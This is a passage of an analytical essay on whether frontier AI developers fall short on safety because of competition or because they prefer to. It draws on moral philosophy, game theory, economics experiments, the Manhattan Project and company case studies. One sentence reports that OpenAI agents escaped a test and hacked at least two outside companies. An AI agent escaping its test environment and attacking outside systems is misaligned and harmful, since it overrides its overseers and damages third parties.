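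Critics on the other side think any slowdown is too much. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* cites an older version of the worry from the blogger Scott Alexander, that a campaign by people concerned about safety would mostly slow the United States and leave the outcome to developers elsewhere. That is a real danger if Chinese developers are close behind and need no help. But Anthropic has written that democracies hold "a substantial lead in compute", which it considers the most important ingredient of frontier AI.

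Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what a lead in AI consists of. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, drones or factories using AI. A Chinese lead would be dangerous if, say, it allowed cyberattacks that America could not detect or repair, but a few months' advantage on a benchmark may not allow that. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could provoke the conflict it was supposed to deter, if Chinese leaders decided to strike Taiwan or American AI projects before it was too late.

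Bauschard's charge that Amodei contradicts himself, by fearing that AI will escape human control yet assuming that it will obey the Chinese government, is less fair. Amodei considers both possibilities, since the military danger arises only if China keeps control of its AI. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* raises a different doubt, that a government's repression of its own people does not by itself make it a threat to others. Repression doesn't make a government harmless either, so the argument depends on what China would do with the lead.

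The argument that China would do it anyway also has less to do with individual companies than they tend to imply. If Anthropic alone slowed down, the United States would still have OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Competition from China might give a company good reason to oppose a national pause without excusing it for cutting its own precautions to beat a competitor in California.

### Whether the argument excuses anyone

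In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but knows that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover pointed out that a hired killer could make the same argument, and that most people would not take it very seriously. But he thought it was very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

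Glover distinguished the argument that someone else would do it anyway from the weaker argument that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No single bandit now noticeably harms any villager, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm. A company that calls its contribution to the AI race negligible is in much the same position. But if a rival would fully replace the company, its contribution makes no difference to the total, rather than a small one.

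Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't defeat the argument either. If the question takes into account that someone else would do the job, the answer is the same as before. Glover warned that a version that ignores what others will do could lead a country to disarm alone and be destroyed.

Glover thought side effects often defeat the argument that someone else would do it anyway. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can do useful research instead, which his replacement might never have done. His refusal may lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Effects can also feed on themselves in what Glover called a spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

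Glover admitted that these effects might not be enough if the scientist was obscure, poor and unlikely to find other work. In that case he would accept the argument, though he added that it might sometimes be better not to publicise the fact. Frontier developers have little in common with that scientist. There are only a few of them, they have other profitable things to do, and a refusal by any one of them would be news around the world. They have also publicised the argument widely, which makes it easier for less scrupulous companies to use.

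Glover also rejected an appeal to fairness. He argued that someone who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, but someone who doesn't vote places no burden on those who do. Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) reply that unfairness may be wrong even when it burdens nobody. AI companies can't rely on Glover's argument anyway, because racing while others hold back leaves the others worse off.

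Bernard Williams objected to judging such choices by their consequences alone. In a case he published in 1973, George is a chemist who needs work to support his family. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. If only consequences mattered, George should accept, since his family would benefit and the research would probably go more slowly.

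Williams thought this reasoning makes George responsible for what another man would do and gives George's deepest commitments no special weight. He also thought it misses why the choice is hard, though Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains that he was not necessarily saying George should refuse. Utilitarians reply that George should also ask whether his commitments are worth having.

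Glover replied more sharply to a companion case, in which a traveller can save 19 prisoners by shooting one. He suspected that a person who refuses in order to preserve his integrity cares too much about his own virtue. He recalled the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* who only ever gave away one thing, an onion. An angel uses it to pull her out of a lake of fire, but when other sinners cling to her, she kicks them off, insisting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

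George's situation resembles the one Anthropic describes, because his replacement would be worse. But George would help by working reluctantly and getting less done than the zealot who would replace him. If, as Amodei believes, Anthropic influences its rivals much more by being at the frontier, it has to do the work at least as well as the zealot would. The comparison fits individual employees better, because a large company can replace one researcher far more easily than the world can replace a frontier developer. Coxon, who left Anthropic rather than contribute to the race, made the choice that the older chemist advised against.

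### Whether it is the real reason

The argument that someone else would do it anyway can be true, and can even excuse a company, without being the reason the company acted. A man who steals a bicycle just before another thief gets to it can truthfully say that the owner would have lost it anyway, even though he took it because he wanted a bicycle.

At most, the replacement argument removes an objection to building dangerous AI. It doesn't give a company a reason to build it, because the company could just as well do something else if the outcome is the same either way. A company that builds it must have another reason, such as profit, ambition, curiosity or a belief that it would handle AI better than its replacement. A company with that belief has a safety motive, but it can't also believe that it makes no difference who builds AI.

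A company that really acts on the argument that someone else would do it anyway should keep checking whether that is still true. It should track how far behind its rivals are, and slow down if they stop. A company with another motive will probably find a new rival to cite. Altman's email to Musk in 2015 was about Google, the founders of Anthropic distrusted OpenAI, and in 2026 American developers often cite China. Each of these did become a serious competitor, so the change of rival is less suspicious than it looks. Stronger evidence of another motive would be a company that kept racing after the rival it had cited dropped out, but so far none of these rivals has.

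## What kinds of evidence can separate constraint from preference

Until a rival drops out, observers have to judge developers' motives from less direct evidence, most of which fits both main explanations. A company that hires quickly, signs large computing contracts and complains about its competitors could be constrained by competition or ambitious, so this behavior isn't evidence for either explanation. An observation helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other.

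### How much an observation is worth

Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. An observer multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio to get their new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The table applies this to a developer that an observer considers equally likely to be constrained or ambitious. The probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

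| Observation | Probability if constrained | Probability if ambitious | Ratio | New chance that it is constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It calls for a joint slowdown | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| It takes an expensive delay alone | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| It takes no such delay | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 42% |
| It delays, but may have had another motive | 0.58 | 0.43 | 1.35 | 57% |

A call for a joint slowdown is weak evidence of constraint, since both constrained and ambitious developers have reason to make one. An expensive delay is much stronger evidence because an ambitious developer would almost never choose one. But most constrained developers would not delay alone either, so the absence of a delay is only weak evidence of ambition.

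The last row shows that a delay is much weaker evidence when the company may have had other reasons for it. Suppose there was a 40% chance that the company would have delayed anyway, perhaps because the model wasn't ready or computing power was short. A constrained developer then delays with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, and an ambitious one with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43. The ratio falls from 6 to 1.35, which makes the delay weaker evidence than a press release. An observer who can rule out the other reasons gets the ratio of 6 back, so it helps to find out what else was happening at the company at the time.

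Weak evidence adds up when the observations are independent. Five such observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have a combined ratio of about 7.6. But a company that has called for a slowdown once will probably do so again whatever its motive, so its later statements add almost no evidence about that motive.

### Five tests

The next table lists five things an observer can look for, with what each kind of developer would probably do.

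| What to look for | Constrained developer | Ambitious developer | What could mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions that cost little | Takes them, since they lose it no ground | Takes the free ones, but skips any that slow it down noticeably | Disorganisation, or a low estimate of the risk |
| Behaviour when ahead | Spends part of its lead on care | Tries to extend its lead | The company may not know that it is ahead |
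| Rules that bind all rivals | Supports strict rules with inspections | Supports rules that it could evade or that mainly burden others | A company may oppose a bill because it is badly written |
| Rivals offering to hold back | Holds back too, once it can check the offer | Keeps racing, or adds new conditions | A constrained developer also races if it doubts the offer |
| Private words compared with public ones | Worries about careless rivals in private too | Talks mainly about winning | Leakers and lawyers choose which documents to publish |

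If a company skips a precaution that requires no extra money or time, competition can't be the reason. Taking such a precaution reveals little, because even an ambitious company would rather win safely and so has no reason to skip it.

A leading company's behaviour reveals most about its preferences when its lead is comfortable but not decisive, because once it has won, even an ambitious developer can be careful without risking its position.

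An ambitious developer may sincerely support a law that binds everyone, though it would rather be the only one racing. The details of its lobbying, especially on inspections, penalties and exemptions, are therefore more informative than its general position.

Of the five tests, a rival's offer to hold back gives the clearest evidence, because it shows directly how the developer treats a careful rival. But the test works only if the developer can believe the offer.

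Private messages are useful evidence because their writers usually don't expect the public to read them. But they can still be sales pitches. Altman's 2015 email to Musk about Google was also an attempt to interest Musk in a project.

### Restraint taken alone

A developer that blames competition for its safety shortfalls is claiming that it wants to take more care and that doing so alone would hurt its business too much. An expensive delay that it takes alone supports the first claim but weakens the second. If a company holds back a model for four months and then recovers, it evidently meant what it said about caution. But it has also shown that the delay didn't ruin it, so critics can reasonably ask why it didn't wait before.

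A delay that barely weakens a company's competitive position is worse for its defence that competition constrains it. Such a delay shows that the company could wait, and it is poor evidence of sincerity because an ambitious company might have accepted it too. Companies therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much ground they lose by delaying. Amodei's estimate that holding back the Mythos-class models used up a large part of Anthropic's lead is useful, but it comes from the company that benefits from it.

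The length of the delay also matters, because a company that can wait six weeks can't necessarily wait two years. A short delay refutes the claim that a company can't hold back at all, which few developers make, but not the claim that it can't hold back until it has solved the hardest safety problems.

The illustrative probability of 0.3 applies to a constrained developer that competition still leaves some room to delay. The strictest version of the constraint view is that a company that pauses alone would not survive, in which case the probability of an expensive delay should be close to zero. One such delay would therefore be strong evidence against the strictest version, but would support the milder one.

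### How states tell fear from greed

Political scientists have long studied how one state can tell whether another is arming out of fear or in order to expand. In 1978 Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which the weapons that one state buys to feel safer make its neighbours less safe. If the neighbours can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state that only wants safety can build fortresses, and they learn something about its motives from that choice. If they can't, fearful and greedy states buy the same weapons.

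AI companies' actions mostly don't show whether they fear their rivals or want to beat them, since either motive would lead a company to train the best model it can. The closest thing to a purely defensive action may be sharing safety research with competitors, since this makes everyone safer without helping the company to win.

Charles Glaser, another political scientist, distinguishes greedy states from those that seek only security, and stresses that they call for different responses. An arms build-up may deter a greedy state, but it may frighten a state that seeks only security into arming further. Concessions may reassure that fearful state, but they risk encouraging a greedy one. Deciding whether to trust AI developers or enforce rules on them involves a similar choice.

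In his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Andrew Kydd argued that a fearful state can prove it isn't greedy by making a gesture that gives up more than a greedy state would, but isn't so risky that a fearful state would not dare to make it. His main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for instance, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without demanding cuts in return.

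The same reasoning applies to the two-developer game. Suppose the developers play it twice, with a share *a* of the total stakes in the first round and the rest in the second, and the rival will take care in the second round only if the developer took care in the first. Earning the rival's trust then raises either kind of developer's second-round payoff from 2 to 4, a gain of 2(1 − *a*) when weighted by the stakes. A constrained developer gains because both take care, and an ambitious one gains because it races while its rival takes care.

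The ambitious developer loses one point per unit of stakes by taking care in the first round, whatever the rival does. It will therefore pretend to be careful as long as *a* is less than 2(1 − *a*), meaning that the first round holds less than two-thirds of the total stakes. The constrained developer loses less by taking care, because it benefits if the rival also takes care. If it puts the chance of that at 25%, it expects to lose half a point per unit, and it will take care as long as 0.5*a* is less than 2(1 − *a*), meaning that the first round holds less than 80% of the stakes.

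Only a gesture that puts between 67% and 80% of the stakes at risk separates a developer that falls short on safety because of competition from one that does so by preference, since both would make a smaller gesture and neither would make a larger one. The exact figures depend on the payoffs, but the result helps explain why observers find small voluntary measures unconvincing.

A convincing gesture has to be a bigger sacrifice for the ambitious developer than for the constrained one, so it should involve giving up some chance of winning. Donating money doesn't separate the two. If a donation could earn the rival's trust before a single round of the game, both kinds of developer would gain two points from that trust and would be willing to give up as much as two points to get it. A company that sacrifices part of its lead therefore gives better evidence of its motives than one that donates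 a sum of the same value.

### Experiments that add or remove an excuse

Observers can't remove an AI company's rivals to see what it would do without them. Economists can run a similar test in a laboratory by giving people an excuse for selfishness, or taking it away, while changing as little else as possible.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked people to choose between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger. One option gave the decider $6 and the stranger $1, while the other gave each of them $5 (Marginal Revolution, *Moral Wiggle Room*, 2006). Most people chose the equal split. In another version, two people decided together, and the stranger got the bad outcome only if both chose it. Each was then much more likely to be selfish. Neither was constrained, since either could have guaranteed the fair result, but each could share the blame.

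In another version, deciders could see what they would earn but had to click a free button to learn how their choice affected the stranger. Many people preferred not to know, and fewer of them behaved generously. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people had been fair in the original game mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the effect of the button in a double-blind experiment.

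The result suggests that the test of inexpensive precautions can also apply to how developers evaluate their own models. A developer that avoids inexpensive evaluations may be doing what these participants did, because a company can more comfortably ignore a danger it hasn't measured. AI developers do have a better excuse than the pairs of deciders, since one careful company can't guarantee a safe outcome for everybody.

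Other experiments have put people in a market. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) had participants choose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal experiments and would have died without the study. The researchers bought and looked after those that participants saved. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46.0% accepted €10 and let the mouse die. In a market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over €20, and the mouse died if they made a deal. Of 36 sellers, 72.2% were willing to trade for €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

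However, the people who decided alone did so only once, while those in the market traded for ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. Their participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the researchers donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less, based on each person's lowest price across all rounds.

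| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Trading in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The market made no significant difference, but repetition did, partly because it gave people more chances to lapse. Of those who decided alone ten times, about 60% changed their price at least once. In this group, 89.5% would take 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 42.1% would in every round.

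Frontier developers make many decisions about safety, so an observer can make almost any developer look ambitious by listing its worst decisions, or constrained by listing its best. A fair observer has to choose which decisions to count before looking at how they turned out, and count the same ones for every company.

Participants in both experiments could not easily use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, because one person's refusal could stop a trade. Direct tests of this excuse have produced conflicting results. In 2023 Bartling and Özdemir found that people did not use it when a social norm condemned the selfish act. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman found in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* that people used it even though they thought the act was wrong.

 

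The team set up markets with five buyers and five sellers, in which every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade only one unit, so a refusal reduced the total number of trades. In another, any trader could serve the whole market, so someone else could make a trade that one person refused. The most harmful trades left the buyer and seller as little as €0.20 in profit to share. In the market where others could step in, 83% of participants attempted such trades, compared with 16% where each could trade only once.

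Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in both markets, so the excuse had changed their behavior without changing what they approved of. Ziegler and colleagues also told some traders about an earlier session in which many people had traded, and others about one in which few had. Those who expected more trading by others traded more themselves.

These results support the developers in one respect. Most of the people who did harm when someone else could step in would probably have refused if their refusal had made a difference, so acting on the replacement argument is poor evidence that a person wants the harmful result. But refusing would have cost the traders only a few cents, so it would be odd to call them constrained, even though their excuse was true.

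Wording alone can also give people an excuse to act selfishly. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked 2,369 people in Germany to make choices such as taking a flight from Munich to Paris or a train that cost €25 more and emitted much less carbon dioxide. Those who chose the flight could win the €25, while choosing the train could trigger a donation to cut emissions. Some participants read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. This sentence didn't change the payoffs, but it made people more likely to choose the polluting options. It also made them think that selfish choices were more common and more acceptable, as one would expect if those beliefs were self-serving.

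The excuse may even affect the test of whether developers support rules that bind all rivals. *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) reports a later experiment in which people voted on a carbon price. Support was five percentage points lower when another buyer could replace a person's purchases, but only if the revenue went to the state budget. The effect is small and concerns consumers, not companies, but it suggests that people who believe their own restraint is useless do not always want a rule that would restrain everyone.

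### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a rare case of a race justified by a rival that turned out not to be racing. Many of its scientists, including refugees from Europe, joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first.

In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015), the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, when the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew as much as the Americans. Wellerstein considers Compton's fear genuine but also self-serving, because it helped him get the faster American programme he wanted. At about the same time, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort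 and gave it a low priority.

The Allies learned this gradually.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German programme is going nowhere |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, who runs the Manhattan Project, replies that he can't treat this as final |
| February 1944 | Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, tells members of Congress that America is probably in a race with the enemy |
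| June 1944 | Stimson describes the race to some of the same people in the past tense |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the Alsos intelligence mission, concludes that Germany has no bomb and is unlikely to get one soon |
| Spring 1945 | The Allies seize the German materials and scientists, which finally convinces Groves |

The project did not stop at any of these points. The Americans tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and used two against Japan in August.

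Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, did stop. In *Rotblat Account*, reprinted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he wrote that once the Germans had evidently abandoned their project, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". In the museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said that James Chadwick, the head of the British team, had told him in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat sailed for Britain that Christmas Eve.

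Rotblat had trouble leaving because security officers had compiled a dossier that accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. He refuted it, but they forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. John Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds after it became clear that Germany would fail.

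Rotblat later described why others had stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

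Rotblat's departure is strong evidence that he had joined because of Germany, but his colleagues' decision to stay says little about why they had joined. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a scientist who had joined only because of Germany had a 10% chance of leaving, and that a scientist with other motives had a 0.5% chance. Leaving would then be 20 times as likely for the first scientist as for the second, which is a likelihood ratio of 20. The ratio for staying would be 0.9/0.995, or about 0.9, which is so close to 1 that staying barely helps to distinguish the two motives.

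An observer also cannot count that weak ratio once for each scientist who stayed, because the scientists shared many of the same reasons for staying. They all worked under secrecy in a country at war with Japan. Martin Sherwin, the historian who interviewed Rotblat, said that scientists at Los Alamos did not hear about the Alsos findings until much later. Wellerstein thinks they seem to have realised by the end of 1944 that Germany would not be the target. In any case, everyone knew by May 1945 that Germany had surrendered.

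People can keep doing something after their sincere original motive for it has gone. The physicist Robert Wilson's fear of Germany may well explain why he joined the work on the atomic bomb, but it can't explain why he was still there in July 1945, after Germany's defeat. In remarks collected in Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), he recalled an intense discussion of why the work was continuing and said, "I thought we were fighting the Nazis, not the Japanese particularly". He later wished he had left when Germany was defeated.

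The case against Groves is stronger, because he knew more than the scientists and had more power to change course. Wellerstein observes that uncertainty about Germany was convenient for Groves, since the possibility of a German bomb could justify almost anything. Rotblat remembered Groves saying at a private dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If Groves said that, Germany was no longer his main reason, even though the Allies had not yet ruled out a German bomb.

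But Rotblat published this account four decades later and did not claim to remember the exact words. In the 1989 interview he recalled a milder version, in which subduing the Soviets was one purpose of the project, which would be compatible with a real fear of Germany. The remark shocked Rotblat, but according to The New York Review of Books, the news about Germany finally made him leave.

If an AI company cited a rival as a reason for racing, then carried on at full speed after that rival dropped out, critics could fairly say the rival was not what kept it racing. But the company might still have been honest when it started. It might have since found a new rival, as Groves did, or its staff might have become too absorbed in the work to stop, as Wilson was.

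Rotblat's case is unusually clear because he had decided in advance what would justify the work. By his own account, he struggled with his conscience for months in 1939 before concluding that only the need to deter a German bomb could justify building one. He could therefore recognise when his reason no longer applied. A developer that names the rival it fears, and says what it would do if that rival stopped, gives outsiders a similar way to check its word.

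## Cheap precautions, costly restraint and differences between rivals

Developers have rarely said in advance what would make them stop racing, so outsiders must judge them mainly by what they have done. The easiest lapses to judge are those a company could have avoided while giving up almost nothing.

### Precautions that cost very little

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House they would publish reports on the capabilities and risks of their major new models. Some of these reports came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, which had not signed the White House pledge, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and reported on it six weeks later. xAI also missed its own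 deadline for a finished safety policy by three months.

Competition may explain why a company launches a model before its safety report is ready, but not why the report is still missing a month later. If the company had not finished its safety tests, waiting for them would have delayed the launch by weeks in a close race. But if it had finished them, publishing the results needed only a few days of staff time, and holding back the report once the model was on sale gave the company no advantage over its rivals.

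Laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to publish safety information. As the deadlines approached, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety policies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But its reviewers said some policies lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

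OpenAI's former exit agreements are even harder to blame on competition. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the clause and had never taken back anyone's shares, though Piper later reported that his signature was on documents giving OpenAI the power to do so. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise. Releasing them required no computing power and did not delay any model. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, without tying them to shares, and said in July 2024 that it was removing them.

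The clauses suggest that OpenAI put its reputation ahead of its employees' freedom to warn the public, or that its executives didn't read the company's documents. Neither explanation would show whether OpenAI would race against a careful rival, because a lapse that competition can't explain may have a cause unrelated to winning.

Protection for whistleblowers has improved unevenly since then. In its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI, among the companies graded, had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after the press exposed its exit agreements. Anthropic now publishes a policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules and preventing retaliation. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 reviewers thought Meta's written policy was reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent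 in other ways. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world, and letting a former employee talk would not slow the development of its models.

Critics often list OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power with these lapses, but keeping it would have been expensive. When OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be provided over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had never come close to supplying the promised amount. OpenAI broke up the team that month and moved its remaining members elsewhere.

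Developers need computing power to compete, so a company would be tempted to break such a promise whether it was constrained by rivals or simply ambitious. But OpenAI had pledged a fixed amount, 20% of the capacity it had in mid-2023, which became a smaller share of the total as capacity grew. If capacity had tripled annually, that share would have fallen below 7% after one year and to about 2% after two. Competition is therefore a reasonable explanation for giving the team too little at first, but a weak one for abandoning the pledge within a year.

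### Scoring companies on their promises

Critics choose which lapses to mention, so a systematic count is fairer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that eventually signed the eight White House commitments. Its detailed rubric, based on those commitments, gave points for behaviour each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. The companies did worst on securing their model weights (the files that make up a trained model), where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

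The scores measure disclosure as much as behaviour. A company might guard its model weights well and sensibly say little about it. xAI got no score because it had made no promise. Still, competition alone would not produce this pattern. OpenAI was competing to build frontier models, yet it disclosed more than Adobe, IBM or Salesforce, which had also signed but were not competing to build them.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the written safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices already in use among the 12 would have scored 52%. If a direct rival already follows a practice, competition probably doesn't prevent a company from adopting it, although adopting all of these practices at once might be a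 burden. Competition is therefore a better explanation for the gap between 52% and a perfect score than for the gap between 35% and 52%.

The Future of Life Institute also lists improvements that it thinks each company could make with "relatively modest effort". It is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI has no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release. Writing down who decides takes little effort, although an executive may not like the answer. But the list also asks Anthropic to restore its promise to pause, which would take more than modest effort if the company ever had to keep it.

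Anthropic has kept at least one of its smaller promises early. In February 2026 it set a goal of being able, by January 2027, to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, so this is good evidence of competence but only weak evidence of what the company would sacrifice for safety.

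### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

A developer gives up more by keeping a finished model off the market than by publishing a report. Axios reported that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned to find and exploit flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Constantin, Anthropic first had models of this class in February, but until their general release in June it gave access only to a few partners that defend against cyberattacks.

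Anthropic said it waited because its safeguards against cyberattacks weren't strong enough. This is a safety reason, but self-interest also favoured waiting. If criminals had used Mythos for a wave of break-ins, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits, angry customers and probably government action. So an ambitious developer might also have waited for some safeguards, though perhaps not for four months.

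Scarce computing power could also explain a limited release, since serving a powerful model to millions of customers takes a lot of it. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. The company could have moved some of its research capacity to Mythos customers, leaving less for its next models. If computing power was the reason for the limited release, Anthropic was protecting its research rather than showing restraint.

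Government pressure can't easily explain the original decision, because Anthropic's disclosure in April prompted the Trump administration to start acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. Pressure may have affected the timing afterwards. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that by mid-June administration officials were accusing Anthropic of failing to honour a new executive order on cybersecurity, and that the dispute led to the company's most powerful products going offline. A company that foresaw such a dispute had a business reason to finish its safeguards first.

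Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Amodei was then a research director at OpenAI, which released the full version nine months later. But publicity explains Anthropic's announcement in April better than it explains the wait until June, because the company got the attention immediately and kept losing sales.

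These other explanations greatly weaken the evidence. In the earlier illustrative example, a constrained developer was six times as likely as an ambitious one to accept an expensive delay. For a constrained developer to be even twice as likely to delay, the chance that Anthropic would have delayed for other reasons must be below 17%. That seems too low for a delay of a few weeks, given how many other reasons there were, but it is more believable for the full four months.

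The delay also held back sales rather than research. A developer can use a model internally while withholding it from customers, and Anthropic said on 4 June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. The lead that Amodei says Anthropic gave up may therefore have been mostly in products on sale. His estimate of its size has some support. In October Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model. The delay took up about half of Anthropic's lead over that rival in that skill.

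*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes Anthropic's "revealed strategy" as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for safety research. The Mythos delay is as consistent with this strategy as with a reluctance to race. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it is time for the longer pause. If so, Anthropic's willingness to use a lead for safety research will matter less than whether it has one.

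### Comparable restraint at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has held back products too. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, after what it called six months of work to make the model safer. In March 2024 it announced Voice Engine, which can imitate a person from a 15-second recording, but limited access to a small group of partners. In July 2025 it postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests, and released it in August.

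Other explanations are at least as plausible here as they are for Mythos. The work on GPT-4 also made it a better product, and OpenAI had no close rival at the time. Voice imitation was a small market with an obvious risk of fraud. The open-weight model would have brought in little money directly, so a few weeks' delay cost little. OpenAI also paused training after its agents escaped a test and hacked at least two outside companies, an incident it revealed in July 2026, but an accident like that would worry even a company that cared only about itself.

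Google's clearest example of restraint came before ChatGPT. By 2021 it had built a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but did not make it generally available. In December 2022, after ChatGPT's release, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, Google's AI chief, told them the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because of the "reputational risk". Google opened a chatbot, Bard, to the public three months later.

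Google held back its chatbot until a major competitor offered one, as a constrained developer would. But it also had a search business to protect. A chatbot that invented facts could have damaged that business, and one that worked well could have drawn users away from search pages full of advertisements. Once ChatGPT was available, Google faced these threats whether or not it released a chatbot. The episode therefore shows that rivalry can end restraint, but not that Google held back for the sake of safety.

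Google DeepMind does not appear to have publicised a comparable delay of a flagship model since. It may not have delayed one, or it may only say less about its decisions than Anthropic does.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei disagreed both about Anthropic and about how to judge a company. Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, posted his nine complaints on 19 October, after criticism of a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. Two days later, Amodei replied with nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer to Anthropic's detriment, and argued that they far outweighed Calvin's examples.

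Several of Calvin's factual claims have independent support. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reported in August on the chip project he listed first. The table assesses all nine entries, using Mowshowitz's summary of the exchange.

| Calvin's entry | Does it hold up? | What it reveals about motive |
|---|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips | Yes, as SiliconANGLE reported | Very little, since every developer wants cheaper computing |
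| $500 billion in computing deals | Yes, and Downing puts the contracts at $800 billion | Anthropic made itself dependent on growth, for whatever reason |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Amodei calls it ordinary business | Very little |
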